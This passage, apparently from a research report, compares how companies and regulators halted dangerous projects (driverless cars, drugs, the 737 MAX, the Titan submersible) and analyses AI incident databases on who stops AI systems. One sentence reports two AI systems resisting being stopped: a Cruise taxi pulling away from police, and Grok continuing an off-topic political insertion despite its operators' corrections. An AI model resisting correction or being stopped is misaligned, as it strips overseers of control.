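Stopping dangerous work can also kill people if whatever replaces it is more dangerous. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimated what German power stations would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal-fired plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution. An early summary of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear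 Energy Saves Lives* (2020), put the deaths at 1,100 a year.

The monetary figure depends on the value the researchers place on a life. If deaths account for 70% of the $12 billion, or $8.4 billion, each of the 1,100 deaths is valued at about $7.6 million. The version published in 2022, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, gives a lower and wider range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution.

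Supporters of the phase-out reply that German coal use fell over the following decade as wind and solar power grew. This is true but doesn't refute the estimate, which compares Germany with what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. The new wind and solar power could then have replaced more coal. A better objection is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the phase-out. The government might have built renewable power more slowly, and then some of the deaths attributed to the closures would have happened anyway. This problem matters more the further ahead the comparison runs.

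Others object that the calculation gives too little weight to a catastrophic accident. Jarvis and colleagues found that even the largest estimates of the savings on accidents and waste were far below $12 billion a year. If a German accident would kill 10,000 people, the closures would have had to avert one about every nine years to offset the 1,100 deaths a year attributed to pollution, or about every 33 years if pollution killed only 300 people a year. Neither rate is plausible for Germany's 17 reactors, although this comparison leaves out the many people an accident would force from their homes.

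On this evidence, closing the reactors before the coal plants probably caused more deaths than it prevented. Germany's decision shows that a government can stop a large and profitable technology, but the reactors may have been safe enough to keep running. The same test applies to the shutdowns at the TVA and in Japan, where coal and gas also replaced some of the lost power. Those halts are easier to defend, because inspectors had found specific faults at the TVA's plants and Japan had just learned that its tsunami defences could fail.

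## Divisions of large firms and companies with one product

Regulators and voters often stopped nuclear plants before it was clear what the owners would have done. Companies that develop cars, drugs and aircraft more often decide for themselves whether to stop a project. Each of these industries has both large firms and companies with one product, so we can compare companies that had similar reasons to stop.

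### Uber's driverless cars

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo being tested by Uber, the ride-hailing company, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking and relied on a human operator to prevent collisions, but the operator was looking at her phone.

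Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one so it could run more cars.

Uber stopped all its testing on public roads the day after one of its cars killed Herzberg, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. But it could expect the state to intervene, so it gave up little by stopping voluntarily. In May it closed its Arizona operation and cut about 300 jobs, KQED reported.

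The pause lasted nine months, and Uber set most of the conditions for ending it, after an internal review and an outside one. When testing resumed on 20 December 2018, Uber limited its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and to 25 mph, down from 45. It put two people in each car again and switched the Volvo's emergency braking back on. It also created a safety department separate from the development teams and let any employee ask for a halt to testing. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, Uber's newer software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. But Uber ran the simulation itself and had studied that crash more closely than any other, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other dangers.

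Uber gave up its self-driving unit in December 2020, mainly because of its cost. The unit was spending about $500 million a year, and Uber had promised investors a profit in 2021, according to *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020). Some large shareholders had pressed Uber's chief executive for months to reconsider the project. The death had also made the project less attractive, as had a competitor's lawsuit and slow technical progress across the industry.

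Uber handed the unit to Aurora, a start-up that worked only on self-driving vehicles, and invested $400 million in the company. In return, Uber received a 26% stake, worth $2.6 billion on paper at Aurora's $10 billion valuation. The deal gave Uber a large A, the value of stopping in the continuation inequality. Uber, which had other businesses, left the project, but the work continued at Aurora, a single-purpose company with half as many employees as the unit.

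### Cruise and General Motors

The carmaker General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, which was developing driverless taxis. On 2 October 2023 another driver's car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise later explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

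Cruise kept its driverless taxis running for another three weeks. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) found that the cars were not safe for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The day after the crash, Cruise had shown officials a video that, according to the DMV, ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. The department learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. The law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct blamed poor leadership and found no deliberate plan to mislead regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal safety officials and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

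The suspension had no fixed end. Cruise had to prove that it had corrected the faults, so the pause depended on conditions that Cruise did not set. A few days later the company also stopped its driverless cars in every other state. Its announcement, quoted by Fortune (2023), described this as a proactive step to "rebuild public trust". But Cruise had kept operating in those states after the crash and stopped only after losing its California permits, so the wider pause is poor evidence of voluntary restraint.

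GM's role in this is unclear. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the law firm's review described Cruise's internal discussions in detail but left out GM's, and that GM was also the firm's client. Anyone who wants to know whether a parent company restrains a reckless division would need to see GM's discussions.

In December 2024 GM stopped paying for Cruise's robotaxis. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand the business and the growing competition, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. It planned to use Cruise's engineers to improve driver assistance in its own cars. An internal capital market is supposed to move resources in this way. But GM acted 14 months after the injury and did not cite safety. The crash probably did make continuing more expensive, since Cruise had spent that time rebuilding its operations without carrying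 passengers in driverless cars.

GM's leaders also had reason to favour Cruise. GM lost $732 million on it in the third quarter of 2023, but its chief executive, Mary Barra, had recently said that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, according to The Robot Report. That would have been more than a quarter of GM's total revenue in 2023.

### Pony.ai

Pony.ai, a start-up that works only on self-driving vehicles, lost its California permit for driverless testing after a much less serious crash. On 28 October 2021, one of its cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont, but nobody was hurt. The DMV suspended the permit on 19 November, its first such suspension, according to Jin and Goh (2021), in *California Halts Pony.Ai’s Driverless Testing Permit After Accident*.

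California took 22 days to suspend Pony.ai and the same time to suspend Cruise. The comparison is small, but it gives no sign that the state was slower to act against Cruise, a subsidiary of the country's largest carmaker. The stakes were different, since Pony.ai had only ten cars on its driverless permit and could still test others with safety drivers, while Cruise was carrying paying passengers.

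Pony.ai started an investigation immediately, but Jin and Goh do not say whether it stopped driverless testing before the DMV's order. The company found and repaired a software fault, and in March 2022 it agreed to recall three vehicles. The Robot Report also describes a later dispute in which Pony.ai lost its permit to test with safety drivers because the DMV had concerns about the driving records of three of the company's 71 drivers.

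Pony.ai survived and now runs driverless taxis in China. Uber and GM both abandoned the robotaxi business, as the theory of internal capital markets might predict, although Alphabet kept funding Waymo. Uber and GM left for financial reasons, so their exits provide little evidence of how they would have treated a division that was dangerous and profitable.

### Pfizer's overnight decision

Torcetrapib was a Pfizer drug that raised "good" cholesterol and was supposed to prevent heart attacks. In 2006 Pfizer was testing it on 15,067 patients. Half took torcetrapib with an older drug, and half took the older drug alone. The week Pfizer halted the trial, an executive told investors that the company was preparing to apply for approval, according to Patient Care Online's *Mortality in Phase III Trial Pulls Plug on HDL-Booster*.

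An independent board was monitoring the trial's safety. On 1 December it found that 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group, as Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) reported. If the drug had made no difference, each of the 133 deaths would have been equally likely to fall in either group. The number in one group would then average 66.5, with a standard deviation of

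√133 / 2 ≈ 5.8

A split at least as uneven as 82 to 51 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The board looked at the figures every month, which made a false alarm more likely, but the final analysis also found a higher death rate with torcetrapib.

The board advised Pfizer to end the trial. Patient Care Online dates the message to late on Friday, 1 December, while Pfizer dates it to the following day. By Saturday afternoon Pfizer had told the FDA, and that night it announced it was stopping every torcetrapib trial and abandoning the drug. Pfizer therefore cancelled the project on safety grounds within about a day, although patients had already died.

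Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, reassured investors that the company had a "broad and diverse" range of products and that its financial forecast for the year was unchanged. This closely fits the argument for multi-product parents. A company with only torcetrapib could not have said this, and its managers might have looked harder for a reason to continue, perhaps in a smaller group of patients.

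The design of the trial also made stopping easier. Nobody at Pfizer could see the results for each group, and a month earlier the board had reported no reason to stop, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). Pfizer's managers therefore could not explain away a small difference in deaths as it grew. When they learned of the difference, outsiders were already recommending that they stop, and ignoring that recommendation would have exposed the company to enormous lawsuits if more patients had died.

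### Merck and Vioxx

Merck was also a large company with many products, but it took much longer to withdraw Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller it had sold since 1999. Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion in sales in 2003, about a ninth of Merck's total. On 23 September 2004 an outside board monitoring a trial told Merck that 3.5% of the patients taking Vioxx had suffered heart attacks, compared with 1.9% of those taking a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug a week later.

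The FDA had not ordered Merck to withdraw Vioxx. KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns* quotes Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, as saying that the company could probably have kept selling it with a stronger warning. Merck's shares fell by 27% the day it withdrew the drug. Merck looks as responsible as Pfizer if we consider only that last week.

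The first serious warning had come in March 2000, when patients taking Vioxx in another Merck trial had about five times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. This was possible, since the trial had no placebo group, but Merck could have tested the explanation by starting a large trial designed to measure heart attacks. Instead it continued to promote Vioxx, and the warning did not reach the drug's label until April 2002.

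Merck also had worrying results from trials in patients with memory problems. By 2001 its own analysis of all the deaths in those trials suggested a much higher death rate with Vioxx, but the company gave the FDA a narrower count of 29 deaths with Vioxx and 17 with the placebo, which included only deaths during treatment or soon afterwards. One of those trials lacked the kind of outside monitoring board that oversaw the trial that ended the drug's sales, and this may be the most important difference between 2001 and 2004.

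Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, used British medical records to study how early the harm from rofecoxib (Vioxx) could have been detected. One method compared patients' use of the drug shortly before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier periods. It would have found a clear association by May 2001, within two years of the drug's launch in Britain. A more conventional comparison with other patients would have taken three years.

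The researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for, so their study does not show how many false alarms the same methods would raise about safe drugs. They also mention that Vioxx might have caused 1.3 million additional heart attacks and strokes worldwide. That figure is probably too high, because it applies the excess risk from a long trial (16 events per 1,000 patients) to all 80 million users. Many people took Vioxx only briefly, and the researchers found a raised risk only after more than three months of continuous use.

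### Sarepta and Elevidys

Sarepta Therapeutics specialises in muscular dystrophy, a group of inherited diseases that weaken the muscles. Its gene therapy, Elevidys, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which mainly affects boys. Sarepta also sells three older Duchenne drugs, so it is not strictly a one-product company. But Elevidys brought in nearly half of its product revenue in 2024, and investors expected most of its growth to come from the therapy.

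Two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys. In June 2025 Sarepta stopped selling it for patients who cannot walk, as Myshko reported in *FDA Wants Elevidys Off the Market. Sarepta Said No* (2025). An adult in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy then died, according to AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025). Both therapies used the same modified virus to carry genes into the body.

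On 18 July, the FDA asked Sarepta to suspend all shipments of Elevidys and halted several of the company's other trials. Sarepta refused to suspend shipments, arguing that there was no new sign of danger in patients who could still walk. It also called the request informal and said it had heard the news at the same time as the public, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Stands Ground Against HHS Request To Stop Elevidys Shipments*.

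The FDA could have forced Elevidys off the market, but the process can take months or even years (WBUR, 2025). Sarepta gave in after three days and stopped US shipments from the evening of 22 July. It cited the need for a good working relationship with the regulator, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*. The FDA decides whether Sarepta can run trials and sell future products, so the company would have found it hard to keep defying the agency even if it was legally entitled to.

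Sarepta's medical argument was partly right. On 28 July the FDA recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk, and that November it formally limited the treatment to them and required its most serious type of warning about liver damage. The pause for these patients had lasted less than a week. Sarepta fits the claim about single-purpose companies less well than its refusal alone suggests, because it had already given up part of its market in June without an order. But when it refused, it had just laid off 500 employees and its shares had collapsed, so it had an unusually strong reason to read the evidence in its own favour.

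### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing makes military aircraft, satellites and several kinds of airliner, but the 737 accounted for 580 of the 806 airliners it delivered in 2018. The newest version, the 737 MAX, had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the airflow. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

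Boeing started work on a software fix, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, sent airlines instructions for pilots. Neither grounded the aircraft. In December the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the worldwide fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency accepted the risk for the months the fix was expected to take. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing all 157 people on board.

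China grounded its 737 MAX aircraft the next day. Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. Canada and then the United States did so on 13 March, after satellite data indicated that the two flights had followed similar paths. Boeing said it still had full confidence in the aircraft but recommended the suspension too.

China's motives are hard to judge, because it was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner. It was also among the last to let the 737 MAX carry passengers again, in January 2023. But regulators in Europe and Canada grounded the aircraft within two days of China. The FAA had the closest access to the evidence, but it had certified the aircraft, so grounding it meant admitting a mistake.

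Boeing kept building the 737 MAX for nine months after regulators grounded it in March 2019. When it announced a production stop that December, it had about 400 aircraft it could not deliver. It restarted production in May 2020, six months before the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again. The production stop was therefore a response to the cost of the grounding, not a safety halt.

The FAA ended its 20-month grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020 on several conditions. Boeing had to make the software compare two sensors and limit how often and how strongly the software could push the nose down. Some wiring had to be moved, and pilots needed new simulator training. FAA staff would also inspect each newly built aircraft before delivery, a job the agency had previously left to Boeing's employees.

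Boeing had enough other business to survive the grounding of the 737 MAX, which cost it more than $20 billion, but it did not ground the aircraft after the first crash. Morton Thiokol also had other products, yet its managers approved the dangerous launch of the space shuttle Challenger. In both cases the project was so important to the people in charge that the firm's other business made little difference to their decisions.

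### OceanGate

OceanGate was a small American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. On 18 June 2023 Titan's carbon-fibre hull collapsed during a dive, killing all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive. The US Coast Guard's investigation report, published in August 2025, concluded that the disaster was preventable.

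In 2018 OceanGate dismissed its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, after he objected that the company had not properly tested the hull of its submersible, Titan. Members of an industry body also warned the chief executive, Stockton Rush, that year about the company's refusal to have Titan independently certified. OceanGate did stop once, after a pilot found a crack in the first hull in 2019. The company scrapped that hull and built another.

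Titan's second hull also showed signs of damage. The submersible carried sensors meant to detect damage in time for the crew to surface. In July 2022 people on board heard a loud bang as it came up from a dive, and the sensors recorded a lasting change in how the hull responded to pressure. OceanGate kept diving without investigating properly, and later left Titan outdoors over a Canadian winter. It had written its own safety rule and then failed to follow it, like some of the managers in the experiments on new products.

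The Coast Guard blamed a culture in which Rush overruled or intimidated people who raised concerns, and found that OceanGate was under growing financial pressure by 2023. It also criticised gaps in regulation. Titan was unregistered and dived in international waters, and the company called its passengers "mission specialists" to avoid the rules for passenger vessels. No outside authority inspected the hull or had to approve a dive.

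OceanGate is the clearest example here of a single-purpose company that would not stop. It had no other product to sell, but fear of losing the business can't fully explain its refusal, because Rush risked his own life on every dive he made. He seems to have believed that Titan was safe. This is the kind of managerial bias that money can't correct in the model of drug development.

### Single-purpose companies that stopped early

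Virgin Galactic sells short trips to the edge of space. In October 2021 its laboratory tests suggested that some materials in its vehicles' joints might be weaker than expected. The company postponed its next flight and started a long maintenance programme early. Its shares fell about 17% the next day, and the company did not return to space until May 2023.

Virgin Galactic had no other business, and nobody had been hurt by the problem it was investigating. But it had already planned the maintenance, so the test results changed the order of its work more than they added to it, and upgrades and staff shortages explain some of the 19-month gap. It also had about $1 billion in cash, enough to survive a long pause. In the cancer-drug study, companies with plenty of cash were slower to cancel weak projects, but cash may also make a one-product company better able to pause.

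The gene-therapy company bluebird bio is more comparable to Sarepta. In February 2021 it suspended its trials in sickle-cell disease after a patient treated more than five years earlier developed leukaemia. It also stopped marketing Zynteglo, its only approved product, because Zynteglo used the same modified virus, although no Zynteglo patient was known to have developed cancer. The FDA put the trials on hold only afterwards. The company later found that the virus was very unlikely to have caused the leukaemia, and the FDA lifted the hold that June.

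Sarepta at first refused to take a similar step after three deaths. The people who ran the two companies may explain the difference, but bluebird also had less to lose, because sales of Zynteglo had barely begun, while Elevidys had earned Sarepta more than $800 million in the previous year.

These two companies did stop, but their examples don't show how often similar companies do. A systematic search would probably find more cases, especially among small drug companies, which have to tell investors when they suspend an important trial.

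### Product range, project size and outside checks

| Case | Builder's other business | Who made the main safety decision | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Extensive | The company | One day after a death |
| Cruise, 2023 | Extensive, through GM | State regulator | 22 days after a serious injury |
| Pony.ai, 2021 | None | State regulator | 22 days after a crash without injuries |
| Torcetrapib, 2006 | Extensive | The company, on its monitors' advice | About a day after the advice |
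| Vioxx, 2004 | Extensive | The company, after its monitors' warning | A week after that warning, but over four years after the first |
| Elevidys, 2025 | Three older drugs for the same disease | The company, under pressure from the FDA | Four days after the request |
| bluebird bio, 2021 | Other gene therapies in trials | The company | After one case of leukaemia |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Extensive, but the 737 dominated airliner sales | Regulators | Three days after the second crash in the United States |
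| Titan, 2023 | Almost none | Nobody | No halt before the fatal dive |
| Virgin Galactic, 2021 | None | The company | Before any harm |

Product range explains little of this pattern. Pfizer and Merck had similar businesses and behaved very differently, as did OceanGate and Virgin Galactic. The size of the project explains somewhat more, since it helps account for why Boeing hesitated and why bluebird suspended sales more readily than Sarepta. But Merck defended Vioxx for years, even though the drug made up only a ninth of its sales.

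Outside oversight with real power explains more of the cases. It accounts for the halts at Cruise and Pony.ai, the grounding of the 737 MAX and Sarepta's change of mind. Its absence partly explains why OceanGate did not stop. It also helps explain the difference between torcetrapib and the early years of Vioxx. Uber, bluebird and Virgin Galactic are exceptions, although regulators could have stopped Uber and bluebird, and soon took action of their own in both cases.

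These ten cases are not a random sample, and the comparison probably favours outside checks, because regulators' orders are easier to find than companies' own halts. The evidence of danger was also stronger in some cases than in others, which could explain some of the delays regardless of the kind of builder.

Regulators also needed information, not just the power to stop a product. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX in 2018 but had left much of the detailed safety work to Boeing. California's DMV could suspend Cruise at once but did not have the full video. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that any arrangement for stopping a system must settle who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts. In the torcetrapib trial, all three were settled in advance. The monitors saw the deaths before Pfizer did and knew what difference in deaths would worry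 them, and the company expected to follow their advice.

That arrangement would be hard to copy in some industries. A drug trial has a comparison group, so the monitors could count deaths and work out whether chance could plausibly explain the difference. OceanGate had one submersible, and an outside board would have had to use a noise and a change in sensor readings to judge whether the next dive was safe.

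## What incident records show about who stops AI systems

AI incident databases contain far more cases than any set of case histories, and several groups of researchers have used them to study how organisations stop or abandon AI systems. The researchers did not set out to compare kinds of builder, but their figures give some idea of who stops AI systems and how much of this an outsider can see.

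### How 241 systems stopped

The largest count comes from Perez, who used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 entries using the same news reports and written rules. Perez dropped 187 entries in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. In 972 of those (80%), nothing stopped the system. The table breaks down the other 241.

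| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or infrastructure provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic technical stop | 32 | 13% |

In one of the private decisions, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its launch in 2016 because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. In 2022 a Brazilian court ordered a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Agencies and courts together ordered 99 stops, which is more than the number of private decisions. That fits the nuclear and company cases, in which outsiders were responsible for many of the stops, but official orders are probably over-represented in the incident records too.

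The categories describe the act that ended the deployment, not the organisation that built the system, so a start-up withdrawing its only product would fall in the same row as Microsoft withdrawing Tay.

### Withdrawals after the harm

Perez's rules do not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016 a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, causing minor bruises, and continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the incident is one of the 972 without a stop. Uber's suspension of road testing and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX do count as stops, although both followed crashes in which the harm was also complete. These cases are hard to distinguish, and anyone asking whether an organisation halts dangerous work would want to count all three.

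Perez gives no figure for later withdrawals among the 972, but another database allows a rough check. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched 2,109 entries in the AIAAIC Repository, a similar public catalogue, for responses such as "suspension", "withdrawal" or "termination", and found 143 (6.8%). If the same share of Perez's incidents ended in a withdrawal, and Perez counted none of these as stops, including them would lower the no-stop figure from 80% to about 73%. So the rule probably doesn't explain the main result, unless the repository misses most withdrawals.

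A bigger problem is that many incidents involve a single finished act, such as a faked video that has already spread, so asking whether anyone stopped the system makes less sense than it does for a fleet of cars. The database also mostly records things that went wrong. It accepts near harms but probably misses most products that companies quietly cancelled before release. The 20% stop rate therefore doesn't measure how often developers stop when they should.

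### Missing authority and missing technology

For each of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez also asked whether one had been possible. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system. In the other 632, nobody could, because they lacked either the legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases).

The proportions reverse for physical harm and for autonomous systems, meaning those that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision.

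| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems with no autonomy | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Autonomous systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The examples suggest that autonomous systems mostly lacked technology to recognise danger in time, so this reversal doesn't show that regulators would be unable to stop a dangerous system if they had the power. Cars and robots make up 23 of the 30 autonomous systems that lacked the technology. In one of Perez's cases, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras had failed to distinguish from the sky. Tesla could still have switched Autopilot off across its fleet afterwards, and a developer faces a similar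 decision when it considers abandoning a project.

Autonomous systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy. Perez leaves the reason open, but part of it may be that driverless cars often need a permit that a state can suspend. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one, a Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer. In the other, xAI's chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

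The figure of 506 depends heavily on two classification choices. One is how to code an incident in which the owner could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to. A coder might reasonably say that a stop was available and unused, or that nobody had the authority to require one. The two models' labels differed on this point in 273 of the 972 incidents, and Perez coded the cases that no other rule settled as having an available but unused stop. Incidents of this kind are some of the most interesting in the database for studying which builders stop voluntarily, but neither label distinguishes them from other incidents.

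The other choice concerns faked images and similar material that spreads through online platforms. Perez's rules classify these incidents as missing legal authority, on the ground that no legal duty to remove the material works across borders. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as missing technology instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%. That is an extreme assumption, but Perez accepts that nobody can reliably screen such material in advance, so some of the cases could fit either category.

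### How reliable the coding is

The two models' answers matched in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Some answers would match by chance, especially when most are "no stop". On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were a modest 0.46 and 0.32.

Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and corrected the models' classification of five. Perez chose harder and more serious cases, so the error rate in the whole set is probably lower than one in five. But even a much lower rate could change the order of the smaller categories, since platform cut-offs and automatic stops differ by only two incidents.

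The main result, that most incidents had no stop, is more reliable than the reversal for autonomous systems, because the classification of autonomy is among the least reliable parts of the data. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, 83% had no stop, and settling the disputed cases the other way would raise the overall figure from 80% to about 86%.

### Systems that organisations abandoned

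Chappidi and Singh studied why organisations abandon AI systems. From their 143 entries, they excluded 52 in which the problem did not involve an AI system or the organisation had not abandoned it. In 77 of the remaining 91 (85%), the organisation abandoned the system after deployment. Ethical concerns, such as bias or surveillance, contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions. Criticism from users, experts or the press contributed to 48, and legal concerns to 38. Organisational dynamics, such as a change in priorities or a lack of support from leaders, appeared in only three, although the study's summary table gives ten.

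Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems, and the answers were very different. The respondents described 12 abandoned systems and five that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have stopped. Organisational dynamics mattered in nine of these 17 cases, and legal concerns in one. Most of the abandoned projects ended before deployment, usually because the data were poor, the model did not work well enough or the organisation lacked money or skills. One abandoned project was an attempt to build a large language model in-house to compete with others in the industry. It ended at the evaluation stage, partly because the organisation found it easier or cheaper to get one from outside.

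The survey is far too small to show how common any of these reasons is, and its respondents chose to take part. But the contrast suggests that public records make outside pressure look more important than it is. The survey also provides little evidence that developers often stop on safety grounds in private, since ethical concerns came up in only three of the 17 cases. In one of the five cases that went ahead, the respondent had warned a client that the system might invent details when reading leases, but the client wanted AI anyway.

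An earlier study, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), examined 40 public campaigns against particular systems, of which 24 had succeeded. In most of those 24, the organisation that built or used the system decided to drop it. When courts or government agencies had to force the decision, it took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours on a case about an algorithm that had cut their home care.

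Johnson and colleagues found that organisations dropped consumer products faster than systems that governments and others used to make decisions about people. This is the closest comparison of companies with governments in these studies, but the difference in speed may have little to do with ownership. People who use a chatbot can see what it does and complain, while someone whose benefits an algorithm has reduced may not know that it exists. The researchers also chose well-documented cases, so their proportions may not hold for others.

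Stand-alone systems were easier to drop than those that other work depended on. If this applies to frontier AI, it is a reason to doubt that parent companies with many products have an advantage. A company that has built a model into its search engine, office software and phones would have much more to disconnect than a company that sells only the model.

A builder can keep selling a system after a customer stops using it. When Los Angeles police gave up PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, the company that made it renamed itself and kept selling to other cities. The study counts PredPol as abandoned because at least one customer dropped it.

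### Governments that stopped their own systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), which looked only at public bodies, found 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Governments imposed bans or moratoriums on 18 of these, mostly facial recognition systems, apparently before any use. Of the other 43, they stopped three during development, nine after a trial and 31 after putting them into use.

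Doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions, public criticism or protest to 26, critical reporting to 24 and legal action to 19. Some decisions had several causes. So governments do stop their own AI systems, sometimes after spending years on them, but about half of those systems were at least partly a disappointment, like the weak drugs in the cancer study. Redden and colleagues had no list of all the systems governments were using, so nobody can calculate what share were stopped.

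### What extra coding could show

Most entries in these databases concern finished products such as chatbots, cars and scoring systems, and few concern large projects still in development, where stopping would mean abandoning a training run. Perez's data also end in May 2026, before the US government directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models that June. Researchers could still learn more from the existing entries by adding a few facts to each.

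The most important variable is the kind of builder. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) uses the AI Incident Database's record of who developed and who deployed each system. The developer and deployer were the same in almost 45% of 962 incidents, and those cases are the best for studying a builder's own decisions. But the paper's label for large technology companies is too broad for this purpose, because it groups OpenAI with multi-product firms such as Microsoft and Amazon. A better measure would be the share of a company's revenue or spending that depended on the product at the time.

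Researchers would also need the date of the first credible warning, the date of any halt, who ordered it and whether the system later returned. Perez's coding scheme already has a field for the person or body that triggered each stop. Withdrawals after harm should have their own category. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) has a category for restrictions that follow an incident, but it is too broad, since one of its examples is OpenAI adding break reminders to ChatGPT. Researchers would also have to drop Chappidi and Singh's exclusion of systems that returned, because it removes every successful pause, including Uber's.

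Even with the builders labelled, we would still need a list of comparable systems that nobody stopped. For medical devices, the FDA's published list of authorised AI devices meets this need. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 of these devices and found that companies had recalled 43, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation.

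*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compares recalls across types of company. Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the 950 devices studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls. After adjustment for clinical testing, medical specialty and period of authorisation, the odds of a recall were about six times as high for their devices as for other companies' devices. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch too early. Listed companies might instead be more willing to recall a faulty device, or have more devices in use, which would make faults more likely to be found. They may also make different kinds of device. Ren and colleagues found that devices combining software with hardware had more than four times the recall risk of software alone.

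The number of cases needed is also large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two stopping rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly this many incidents from each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If single-purpose companies stopped after 5% of incidents and large firms after 10%, n would be about 430. The databases might contain that many incidents, but many come from the same few companies. Richards and colleagues counted 41 Tesla crashes in one category alone, and these reflect one company's policy rather than 41 independent decisions. There are far too few cases involving training runs for this method, so a researcher would need developers' records of which warnings they received and what they did next.

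## Pauses by frontier AI developers

Google built one of the first capable chatbots but did not offer it to the general public for nearly two years. It announced LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that executives had rejected engineers' requests to release it, at least once because it fell short of Google's safety and fairness standards. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. About ten weeks later Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA.

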